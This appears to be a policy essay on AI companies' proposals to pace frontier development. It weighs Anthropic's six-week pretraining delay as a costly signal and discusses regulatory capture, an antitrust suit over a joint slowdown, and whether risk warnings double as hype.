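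Amodei might have had a competitive motive. OpenAI had released Astra nine days earlier, and a company that has just lost its lead benefits if everyone slows down while it catches up. But he had already said in January that he would prefer a joint slowdown, and he signed the employees' statement in July. The timing is therefore weak evidence that Astra prompted the call.

His rivals' support is weaker evidence of what they would do, because agreeing required almost nothing of them, and a leader who planned to keep racing could have endorsed the call just as warmly. They may still have meant it, as Hassabis had said much the same in January, before anyone had to respond to Amodei.

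OpenAI and Anthropic both went on to release stronger models in November, but this doesn't settle how rivals responded. The companies had probably been preparing the models for months, and Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. That allowance makes his proposal easier to accept, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a company has broken it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had anticipated this difficulty. He told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

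### A delay of six weeks

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in November. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

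A delay is a better signal of caution than a speech because it hurts a company that wants to race more than it hurts one that wants to slow down. Suppose a six-week delay costs a racing company $2 billion in lost advantage, but costs a cautious one only $0.5 billion because it values the extra time for safety work. If a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion in customers, recruits and goodwill in Washington, only the cautious company will accept the delay. If the reputation is worth $3 billion, both will accept it, and observers can't tell from the delay which company is cautious.

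How much the delay hurt Anthropic is hard to estimate. Epoch AI had rated Anthropic's best model roughly level with OpenAI's in mid-November, so six weeks could decide which company led in the spring. But smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic could use the idle chips for other work. Outsiders also don't know when it would have been ready to start without the delay.

The delay probably had a tiny direct effect on AI progress. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on whether other companies follow.

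Amodei expects rivals to copy responsible practices, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Rivals would then be copying a responsible practice instead of an Unsafe move, and they wouldn't need to believe any forecast to do so. But the only evidence he offers is his own experience, and he admits that the method works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

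There were some early signs of imitation. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators after the September essay, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". A postponed training run at OpenAI or Google DeepMind that their own evaluators could confirm would be a better sign than a desire to pace.

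### Would slowing down protect the leaders?

Critics often accuse the companies of regulatory capture, or wanting rules that suit themselves and burden everyone else. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed this among the objections to the July statement, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made the same charge against Amodei's November proposals.

Rules can work as a barrier to newcomers. If evaluators and audits cost $100 million a year, a company earning $47 billion a year, as Anthropic was in May, would spend about 0.2% of its revenue on them. A newcomer that has raised $2 billion would spend 5% of that money each year. A limit on the rate of progress could also protect the leaders, because a newcomer has to improve faster than they do to catch up.

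This doesn't show that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from a rule that the public needs. Anthropic also accepted evaluators and a delay before any law required them, which raised its own costs but not its competitors'. The capture argument is strongest against rules that would apply equally to companies at the frontier and those far behind it.

The AI Daily Brief also reported the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The race models give the industry a partial defence, because a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anybody safer. Fudan University relayed a report that made the same argument about a full pause and recommended that laboratories in several countries suspend work together, with effective verification. But Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down at least a little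 on its own.

### The antitrust suit

Rivals that slow down together may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Customers have a plausible complaint in principle, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting competition.

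US antitrust law generally forbids agreements, not similar decisions made independently. Four chief executives who publicly support the same essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But the suit raises a problem for the race models, in which companies can keep to a safe pace only if each watches the others and responds to what they do. A plaintiff could present that pattern as evidence of an agreement.

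Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. For now, it is legally safer for a company to delay on its own than jointly with rivals.

The suit also makes it more expensive to support a slowdown in public, but it doesn't make such support more believable, because a sincere chief executive and an insincere one would face the same legal bills.

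### Do warnings advertise strength?

A company that warns about its technology also tells people that the technology is powerful. An investor who reads that AI could soon take over the internet may conclude that AI companies will be worth a lot. Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of hype for publicising the risks.

Amodei's main example doesn't fit this suspicion very well. The swarm belonged to OpenAI, and he stressed that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. Few companies would advertise by saying they can't fully control their products. His other reason for slowing down, that AI now helps build its successors, is much closer to an advertisement, since Anthropic's investors had been hoping for this.

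Rivals can also read that second reason in two ways. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm keeps racing as long as the growth rate of its profits from progress exceeds the rate of disaster. A laboratory that thinks racing will increase its profits by 50% a year, and that disaster strikes at a rate of 40% a year, will therefore race. A warning that raises its estimate of the disaster rate to 60% would make it willing to stop. But if the same warning convinces it that AI is improving itself, it may also raise its estimate of profit growth to 70% and keep racing.
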